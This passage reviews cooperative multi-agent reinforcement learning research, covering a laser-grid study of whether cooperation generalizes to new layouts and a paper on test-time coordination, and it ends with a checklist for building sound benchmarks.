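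*Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) studied whether trained teams can handle layouts they haven't seen. Their agents cross a grid to reach exits, and one agent may have to block a laser so that another can pass. A logic solver checks whether any plan within a time limit would succeed without such help. Of 100,000 random layouts, about 98% had a solution but only 8% required cooperation. Generating layouts that are merely solvable will therefore produce mostly tasks that don't require cooperation.

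When layouts could be solved without help, training on 500 layouts instead of one raised the average share of agents reaching an exit on new layouts from 31% to 81%. The whole team succeeded in up to 79% of attempts. When layouts required help, at most 29% of agents reached an exit, and the whole team succeeded in at most 0.4% of attempts. In a second experiment, on layouts that required particular patterns of help, there were 332 complete successes in 15.75 million evaluations.

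Agents earn a reward for their own exits and none for blocking a laser, so a helper may never learn that blocking was useful. Relative overgeneralization therefore isn't the obvious explanation for this failure. The result still shows that skill at the individual part of a task can carry over while cooperation doesn't, and that a score with credit for partial success can hide this.

Conditions can also change during an episode. *Beyond Training Time, Test-Time Coordination is Essential for Cooperative MARL* (Lee, Sathish and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard benchmarks keep the objective fixed and report the final return, so they don't measure how quickly a team recovers from a change. In the paper's example, four agents must each take a different lane, and the correct assignment changes every 25 steps. Only a central coordinator can see the new assignment. Teams that received regular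 instructions from the coordinator did better than teams without one.

This example was built to support an argument, which weakens it as a test. Agents that can't see the new assignment can't follow it, so the result mainly shows the value of that information. Choosing the same lane is also miscoordination rather than a retreat to a safe outcome. The proposed measurements are still useful. For example, a researcher could change the penalty after training and record how long a hunting team takes to adjust. If the penalty is removed, a team that has stopped hunting won't detect the change unless its agents can observe the penalty.

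### Checks for a new benchmark

- Calculate the tipping point first, and test penalties on both sides of it. In the penalty game, the published comparison of nine algorithms skipped the penalties closest to it.
- Set the penalty to zero and change nothing else. The control for penalized navigation also removed the need to arrive together.
- If the penalty covers a region of joint behaviour, train a single controller on the task. Nobody has reported this for the banded half-cheetah.
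- Add noise without changing the average payoffs. The fully stochastic firefighting game probably reduced the average penalty as well.
- State every reward, the length of an episode and who pays the penalty. Hu and colleagues' predator-prey score of 40 is hard to interpret because the penalty is missing.
- Publish the return of every seed and count the runs that reached the optimum. For the climbing game, readers have to work this out from averages.
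- Match exploration, tuning, starting values and tie rules across methods. A tie rule reversed the result on the 8 × 8 grid.
- Count joint successes and failed attempts. The laser layouts show how partial rewards can hide a near-total failure to cooperate.
- Repeat the test at a larger size. The gain from choosing the best joint action disappeared between the 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 grids.
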